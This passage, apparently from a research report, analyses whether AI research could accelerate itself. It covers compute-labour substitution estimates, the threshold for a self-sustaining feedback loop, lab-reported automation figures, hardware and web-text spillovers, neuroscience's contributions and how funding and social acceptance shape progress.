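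In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors had needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady, which implies that β is well above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that reach the same conclusion for software and AI algorithms.

### People and experiments

According to the Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, total staff at the leading AI labs grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. These counts include sales and operations staff, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

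Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the total computing power of AI chips has grown by about 3.3x a year. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly feed into a public product. Chinese companies and the developers of the open OLMo 3 models seem to divide their compute in similar proportions. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing a model.

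Whether companies could make progress with many more researchers and no more compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table below shows the large effect of σ on research effort if labour becomes abundant while compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
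|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (substitutes) | 4.3x effort | 30x effort |
| σ = 1 | 3.2x effort | 10x effort |
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 1.8x effort | 1.98x effort |

In the bottom row, even unlimited labour could only double the effort, because every idea would still have to wait for an experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily swap one input for another will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. They therefore fitted

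ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is staff, w is pay and r is the rental price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to pay over the period, and companies bought much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of frontier models. An experiment at nearly full scale takes much more compute now than it did in 2016, so a company with ten times the compute may not be able to run ten times as many useful experiments. When they counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

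There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the compute figures are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no annual data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% figure for the same company and year implies a ratio closer to nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. The second estimate is more vulnerable because the assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. Since the equation also includes training compute, only variation in headcount remains to be explained.

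Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The difference matters most if an AI system can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more copies of it, which would look for still better algorithms. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu show that progress accelerates on fixed hardware as long as λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, compute caps the research effort, and progress accelerates only if β is negative. But a negative β would mean that a fixed human staff could also have produced the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

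### The feedback loop

AI can speed up researchers' work without completely replacing them. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no staff or compute.

They avoid the more common term, recursive self-improvement, because people use it for several different things. They also reject the 1965 claim by I. J. Good, a British mathematician, that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Even fully automated research slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

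The condition follows from the growth rate, Ȧ/A. For the growth rate to rise along with A, a 1% increase in A has to raise Ȧ by more than 1%. Efficiency affects Ȧ in two ways. Its direct effect is the exponent in the Jones formula, 1 − β. The other effect runs through the models and has three links, each an elasticity, or the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%:

- p, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency
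- q, the response of research effort to capability
- λ, the response of algorithmic improvement to research effort

The strength of the chain is the product of its links, and the total effect is the sum of the two routes. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

(1 − β) + λ × q × p > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × q × p > 1

This form is more useful because λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, since efficiency and research effort have each grown by about 3x a year. They estimate p from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute. On their scale, p is about 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. As a rough check, effective compute growing by 15x a year would add about 18 points a year, somewhat more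 than the 14 Epoch AI observes.

That leaves q, the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

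A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the elasticities stayed constant, a loop with 9% per point would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow a little over twice as fast as it would from outside research inputs alone. But the acceleration would level off, and progress would slow again if those inputs stopped growing.

### How fragile the 9% is

According to the AI news site gentic.news, the fourfold gain is the median answer from a March 2026 poll in which 130 Anthropic research staff estimated their own output with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. The Anthropic poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points were measured with Opus 4.8.

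Even if staff do become four times as productive, research effort would not quadruple, because research also takes compute. If salaries are a third of research spending, and spending shares reflect what each input contributes, research effort would rise to about 1.6 times its previous level.

Averaging over the whole period, by contrast, pushes the estimate down, because early coding agents may have helped very little, with nearly all the benefit arriving recently. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the current effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising for similar reasons, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

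The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. It depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, for which published figures differ widely. Keeping research effort at 3x a year and p at 6.5 gives the following values:

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10x | 2.10 | 7.3% |

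The threshold almost equals the 9% at 6x, the central estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The loop is already strong enough at 10x, Anson Ho's best guess. But research effort may now be growing much faster than 3x, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

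Another way to estimate q does not rely on staff opinions. Older work on the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer implies that one extra ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. To convert this to research effort, Cunningham and colleagues multiply by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The result reaches 15% only if that share is at least about half. No laboratory has published its share, but it was probably still small in 2026.

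So the calibration does not reliably show whether the threshold has been crossed. It is more useful for identifying which numbers would settle the question, most of which the laboratories already have.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

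Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead, and it may do work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the 26% cannot be converted into a pace of progress.

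OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by a member of the research organisation. Before June, total agent time had been less than human working time. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth over $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown considerably.

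An hour of agent time is not equal to an hour of a researcher's time. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as its usage figures.

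Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is compatible with the rise in its index, because a company can delegate a quarter of its work without producing better models twice as fast.

All of these figures are self-reported, and the companies chose what to measure. An earlier case suggests treating them with caution. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Its own research had also shown that people have trouble estimating how much AI helps them. A poor survey can understate an acceleration as well as exaggerate it, and METR also criticised the report for overlooking the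 possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that public benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. They propose that companies track other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. A company that was replacing researchers with AI would presumably spend a growing share of its budget on compute. That evidence would come from the company's accounts, not from people's impressions of their own productivity.

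### Compute, labour or judgement

If AI makes research labour abundant, some other input could hold progress back. People who expect progress to accelerate think labour has been the main constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, their sum starts growing at close to the AI rate.

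That argument is about technology in general, with the qualification that progress should speed up most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics. AI research is a branch of computer science, but its experiments are now expensive enough that it is reasonable to compare it with particle physics.

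Ho argues in his Epoch AI essay that compute is a bottleneck. He quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas work only at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so small experiments might have led researchers to discard an idea that later became very important. Researchers need large runs to judge both kinds of idea.

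Ho also argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion credit researchers with gains that came from running the Transformer at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence on training compute with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

If capability is limited by whichever is further behind, algorithms or training compute, then once algorithms are ahead, improving them adds nothing until training compute catches up. A sudden supply of brilliant AI researchers would not raise capability in the meantime.

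OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that its researchers have no spare compute. New security rules cut the processors allocated to experiments with its Astra model by 59% in a week, but researchers soon used more processors for work on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If labour had been the scarce input, more of the freed processors might have stood idle.

The opposing side has answers to most of this. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they had large budgets and looked for such methods. Researchers on a fixed budget would look for different ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Improvements in data may also depend less on scale, and AI systems could help build the simulated environments in which models practise. Finally, researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer. In Whitfill and Wu's second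 model, a team that can predict the outcome of a frontier run from a run one thousandth the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same chips. Their conclusion still holds if the ability to extrapolate stays fixed, but the compute constraint would loosen if AI systems became steadily better at it than people.

Much therefore depends on research judgement, the ability to pick promising questions and recognise dead ends. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows why even a few human tasks could matter. It treats research tasks as complements, so doing one kind faster cannot fully make up for slowness in another. In this model, improvements in AI have two separate effects. The same chips do more of the work that AI can already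 do, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If the first effect is large enough and the second too small, people become the constraint. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the limiting step as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A METR experiment from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives the best direct evidence that AI agents still lack something as researchers. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in the fastest time. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but more or less stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The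 agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it may not hold for research in general.

Anthropic has contrary evidence from comparing the decisions people made during AI research with those Claude would have made. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from about 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project someone has already defined is easier than choosing the project, but the improvement took only a few months.

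Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks will prevent a runaway acceleration, but he still gives about a 15% chance that algorithmic efficiency improves 100,000-fold within a year.

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would triple for some two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. On the assumption that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. The groups were tiny, but both evidently expected other obstacles to remain after AI became very good at research.

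Laboratories could test whether researchers and compute are complements by randomly varying how much of each their research teams get, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements, and AI researchers alone would not keep progress accelerating for long.

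## What AI takes from neighbouring fields

The chips that AI researchers need for their experiments were at first developed for other customers. Researchers didn't have to pay for that development, but they couldn't choose when an advance arrived, and they could adopt it only once it was good enough and cheap enough.

### From video games to neural networks

Until the 2000s most AI researchers used central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that can run almost any set of instructions. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains why more specialised machines rarely survived. Microprocessor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, so a new general-purpose chip could quickly overtake a specialised one. Developing a new chip also takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, and AI laboratories were too small a market to recover that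 cost.

CPUs were badly suited to neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Each number in the result is a separate sum, so a suitable machine can calculate thousands of them at once. A CPU calculated them more or less in order, fetching data from memory through a single channel that soon filled up.

Companies developed graphics processing units (GPUs) in the 1970s for video games and animated films. To draw a picture, a computer repeats the same simple arithmetic for many points, so GPUs could do many operations in parallel. Researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s, which made deeper networks practical, including AlexNet in 2012. Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four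 GPUs.

Companies then began to design chips for neural networks. Google's TPU, for example, is optimised for matrix multiplication. Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, grew from a supplier of games hardware into a large part of the computer industry. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares Nvidia's revenue with total US investment in computer equipment. The ratio was 1% in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. It isn't a true market share, because Nvidia sells worldwide and many customers still bought its chips for games, but it roughly shows how much spending on this kind of chip grew.

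### What a dollar buys

Estimates of price-performance vary considerably with the hardware and the period. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, found that computing power per dollar rose tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* gives a much slower rate for GPUs, with the lowest price of a given computing speed falling by about 17% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* estimates that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that researchers typically used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time.

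| Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in general, over a quarter century (AI Impacts) | 1.78x | 1.2 years | 316x |
| Cheapest GPUs, to 2019 (AI Impacts) | 1.20x | 3.7 years | 6x |
| GPUs used for machine learning (Epoch AI) | 1.40x | 2.1 years | 28x |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 54x |

Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 2019 estimate uses single-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 bits. AI developers have since moved to shorter formats that chips process much faster, so they gained more than this estimate suggests. For the newest figure, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the bits in each number, so halving the bits and doubling the operations does not count as an improvement. The 90% interval runs from 1.36x to 1.66x a year.

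Comparing two individual chips over a longer period gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times more cost-effective, an improvement of 1.49x a year over nine years.

Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs the TPU itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, whereas GB300 buyers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If demand from AI companies lets Nvidia raise its prices, measured price-performance falls even though the technology hasn't changed.

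### How far chip-making now depends on AI

Three parts of a frontier AI chip are hard to make in quantity: logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the dies; and advanced packaging, which joins the two with very short, dense connections. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis shows each part's share of component spending.

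| Part | Share of world supply used by the four designers, 2025 | Share of component spending, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | 15% |
| Advanced logic dies | About 12% | 13% |

Whether chip-making is still an outside source depends on the part. Most advanced logic dies go into phones, computers and other products, whose makers still pay for most of the progress in manufacturing the dies. The types of memory and packaging used in AI chips have almost no other large customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and had little reason to do so other than demand for AI chips.

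Spending by AI companies can therefore make an advance happen sooner, which it couldn't do when game sales funded the hardware. Reliance on this spending also makes the supply of chips more sensitive to AI budgets. A fall in AI spending would remove nearly all the demand for advanced packaging but only a small part of the demand for logic.

### Memory and electric power

A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The channel between memory and processor, which held back CPUs, is therefore a problem again for chips that calculate far faster. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) widens the channel but is expensive. Spending on components for AI chips grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. HBM's share of component spending rose from 52% to 63%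 in under two years.

Epoch AI infers from the designers' large share of the supply that memory and packaging, not logic, were the main limits on chip production in 2025. This is plausible, but a buyer can use 90% of a product without a shortage. Epoch AI also estimated the quantities from company revenues, because the companies don't publish them.

Electricity is another spillover, since utilities built power stations and grids for homes and factories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 13.5 a year earlier. That is close to the peak demand of New York State. The estimate is the rated power of the chips sold, 11.8 gigawatts, multiplied by about 2.5 to include cooling, networking and other equipment, so actual consumption may be lower.

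Chips' energy efficiency has improved more slowly than training compute has grown. The best chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, a gain of 1.26x a year, while training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year. Most of the increase in compute therefore has to come from more power or longer training runs. Some of the largest runs, such as the one for Grok 3, have needed over 100 megawatts.

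A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, or longer if permits or local opposition cause delays. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion opens on time, limits on electricity supply will have slowed but not stopped the growth of the largest sites.

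### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the history of GPUs to argue that hardware affects which ideas succeed, as well as how fast they progress. An idea wins what she calls the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example of an idea whose adoption was delayed. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter contributed to a network's error, appeared in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988. By 1982 researchers had convolutional networks, the design AlexNet later used, and in 1989 they trained them with backpropagation. Yet most of the field took about two more decades to accept deep networks as promising.

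There is good evidence that hardware helped hold back neural networks. In the early 1980s some researchers were already arguing that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Several groups built such machines, but most suited logic programming, the dominant approach to AI at the time. The few chips made for neural networks were short-lived because they had no consumer market to pay for the next version. Thinking Machines, which made a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after it lost its military research funding. Software also held neural networks back, because the field's main languages, LISP and Prolog, suited rules and logic much better.

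But the falling price of computing can also explain the same history, without any special role for the type of machine. At the AI Impacts rate of tenfold every four years, a dollar bought about 100,000 times as much computing power in 2012 as in 1992. If GPUs were, say, 100 times better than CPUs for neural networks, their advantage equalled eight years of that growth. On these figures, a good parallel chip in 1990 might have brought the breakthrough forward by several years, though hardly by two decades. The breakthrough might have come earlier still if early success had attracted researchers and money.

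AlexNet also needed a very large set of labelled photographs, which its designers had because people had put millions of pictures on the web. Hooker stresses that a breakthrough depends on several conditions and that failure in any one can prevent it. The long wait for neural networks therefore supports a weaker version of her argument, that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea, but doesn't show that hardware alone decided the outcome.

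A more direct test is to run one idea on two kinds of machine. Researchers reported in 2019 that capsule networks, which were designed to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. This shows that current chips can put an idea at a disadvantage, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would have turned out better on different hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such questions are difficult to answer.

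Now that companies design chips for AI, the hardware lottery may favour established methods more strongly. A new chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than about three years, so designers concentrate on models that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for Transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. The Transformer already trained faster on GPUs than the older LSTM, because it can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so the gains they measured don't include the time saved by this parallel processing.

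Researchers have some influence over chip design, however. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for those machines. Some chip makers already sell processors that can skip calculations involving zeros, which earlier chips couldn't do. Getting suitable chips made is easier for methods that big companies already want than for an unproven idea.

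### Text written for other purposes

Web text is a second spillover, which developers got for little more than the cost of collecting it. Unlike faster chips, it is a stock they can use up.

Estimates of how much training text is left are rough. According to Stanford HAI, leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens, more than the roughly 10 trillion that Bengio and colleagues estimate for all high-quality public text. Both figures can be right, because developers also use lower-quality text, and "high quality" has no agreed definition. Some leading researchers say that the good text has already run out. Epoch AI projects, under certain assumptions, that developers will exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032.

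If training datasets keep growing by 2.5x a year, having ten times as much text would postpone that date by only two and a half years. Developers can make the supply last longer by choosing data more carefully or by using the same text more than once.

New web pages are also becoming less useful as a source of human writing. The research company Graphite found that since January 2025, AI has produced more than half of newly published online content. Any such count is difficult because it depends on telling AI writing from human writing. Still, a developer who collects new pages today will get a lot of text written by other models.

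Synthetic data has not yet replaced real data, and there is still no clear evidence that it can make up for a shortage of real text in pre-training large general-purpose models. Stanford HAI reports that mixing synthetic data with real text can sometimes make pre-training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on real text alone. Small models trained entirely on synthetic text have done well at narrow tasks, and synthetic data is more useful in post-training than in pre-training.

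Developers have started to pay for material that isn't freely available. In May 2025 the New York Times agreed to let Amazon train models on its articles, and Meta was reportedly negotiating with other news organisations. As with chips, AI companies are starting to buy what they once got as a by-product. But buying access to existing archives adds little to the total amount of text, whereas orders for memory chips lead manufacturers to build more factories.

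### Ideas from other sciences

Neuroscience has the best-known claim to have contributed ideas to AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical switch, and Frank Rosenblatt later developed this idea into the perceptron, a machine that learned. Convolutional networks are based on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that the brain's visual system processes images in stages. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, resembles the way connections between neurons sometimes fail.

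Psychology contributed to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *The Computational Lens* (2023) traces the inspiration for reinforcement learning to research on how animals learn. In the 1980s, researchers trained in electrical engineering brought statistics into language processing, using probability methods for handling speech. Today's language models still learn by assigning probabilities to the next token. Gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce an error, came from optimisation. The mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described it in 1847. The 1976 version of backpropagation came from Seppo Linnainmaa's work on how rounding errors build up in a calculation.

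Citation studies are one way to check whether such borrowing continues. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a database of academic papers going back to 1950 and found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. *evolution of AI* (2019), a short summary of the project, also mentions a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science.

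Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined about 77,000 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. They found that 54% of citations went to computer science in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. To measure diversity they calculated

diversity = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of citations going to each field. The result is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Mathematics gained ground among the fields outside computer science, mainly at the expense of linguistics.

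These figures show whose work NLP researchers cite, which is only loosely related to where their most useful ideas came from. Researchers stop citing an idea once it becomes standard. Hardly anyone who uses gradient descent cites Cauchy, and a paper on convolutional networks is more likely to cite an earlier network than Hubel and Wiesel. If researchers find a statistical idea in a machine learning paper and cite that paper, the citation counts as computer science. Citation counts also can't measure what faster chips contributed. Wahle and colleagues note that some citations matter far more than others. The software they used to assign papers to fields is right about 86% of the time.

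The falling shares suggest that AI researchers now read less widely, or at least cite less widely. Neuroscientists have noticed the same change. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes exchange between neuroscience and AI as far less common than it used to be.

### Does neuroscience still matter?

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the major leaps in AI share an origin in neuroscience. Their paper came out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. They expect the next leaps to address three weaknesses: AI systems handle the physical world badly, they generally stop learning once training ends, and they need enormous amounts of data and energy.

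For the second weakness, Zador and colleagues point to how the brain divides the work of memory. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly extracts general patterns from many of them. Replay during sleep passes memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, so new learning doesn't overwrite old knowledge. Current AI systems can look up documents or keep a long conversation available, but Zador and colleagues regard these as workarounds because the model itself doesn't change.

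Some of the history that Zador and colleagues rely on is weaker than they make it sound. They list the discovery that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward, but also say that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had independently worked out the same signal for reinforcement learning, so the two fields arrived at the same idea separately. They also say that the Transformer, like earlier designs, came from academic research, although most of its inventors worked at Google.

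The Transformer is also the main example for the other side. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* accepts most of the early borrowings but argues that AI has since moved away from the brain. Before 2017, recurrent networks, which keep an internal state as neural circuits do, seemed the best way to handle language. Transformers, which have no such state, replaced them. Zador and colleagues trace the Transformer's attention mechanism to the brain's selective use of its resources. According to the essay, the resemblance is mostly in the name, because the mechanism scores the relationship between every pair of words using a multiplication that would be awkward to perform with neurons.

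The case against neuroscience is stronger for the recent past. Most of the gains in language models that researchers have traced came from the Transformer, larger training runs and better data. Of these, only the Transformer has any link to the brain, and that link is disputed. But this is weak evidence about robots or systems that learn continuously, where progress has been slower. Zador and colleagues offer a research plan but no measured gain yet that could be compared with those from other methods. Their plan also suits GPUs poorly, because they recommend sparse computation, in which most of the system stays inactive until something happens, and GPUs are built for dense computation.

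### Which spillovers could forecasters see coming?

AI Impacts notes that forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, have often extended the trend in price-performance to estimate when the hardware for a human-like mind would become cheap. The trend was useful but imprecise. At the long-run rate, a dollar would buy 316 times as much computing power after ten years, but at the GPU rate measured in 2019, it would buy only 6 times as much. Someone who assumed the slower rate would continue would have badly underestimated the chips of the 2020s.

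How researchers would use the hardware was harder to predict. A forecaster in 1990 could have known that neural networks needed cheap parallel computing, and roughly when computing in general would become cheap enough, but hardly anything suggested that the right kind of chip would be developed for video games. Similarly, the web's growth was easy to follow for years before anyone knew how much a model could learn from it.

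New ideas were even harder to predict. Extending a curve in 2016 would not have shown that a new design was about to replace recurrent networks. Backpropagation, however, was available for decades before it became important. Forecasters could have asked which known methods would start to work as computing became cheaper, though that approach only covers ideas that already exist.

Chip prices may have become harder to forecast. The long-run trend comes from a period when many industries paid for better processors, and a fall in demand from one of them made little difference. Forecasts of memory and packaging now have to include a forecast of AI companies' spending.

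## How social acceptance speeds or slows progress

AI companies can keep ordering chips only while someone is willing to pay for them and governments let the companies build and run data centres. Social acceptance affects the pace of progress through four channels. Public research money pays for work that has no customers yet. Private money comes from customers, who pay for what a model can already do, and from investors, who pay for what they expect it to earn later. The law determines whether a company may train a model, sell it, buy certain chips or connect a data centre to the grid. Staff and managers also have to be willing to do the work, even when it is funded and legal.

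When support for AI fell in the 1960s and 1970s, governments provided much of the funding. In 2026, a much larger share comes from customers, shareholders and lenders. Some of the clearest halts to AI work have come from within AI companies.

### From adoption to capability

Adoption means that more people use AI, or use it for more things. It doesn't change a finished model's ECI score, and serving users takes chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

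Adoption speeds up capability growth mainly by funding it. After covering the cost of running a model, a company can put the remaining revenue from customers towards the next one. Rising sales also attract investors, who may put in much more than customers do. Anthropic describes roughly this plan in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), it aims to reinvest revenue in research, talent and computing, and to use customers' feedback to improve its models.

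More use doesn't always mean more money for research, though. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors that usage had gone up, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. If a company halves its price, usage has to double to keep revenue the same, and the extra usage needs more computing power. Unless running the model has also become cheaper, such a cut speeds up adoption but leaves less money for research.

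### Earlier losses of support

Funders have withdrawn from AI before, and progress was often slow around the same time. The timing alone doesn't show that funding cuts slowed progress, because slow progress is also a good reason to cut funding.

In 1966 the US Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to. The US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation, according to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes their account.

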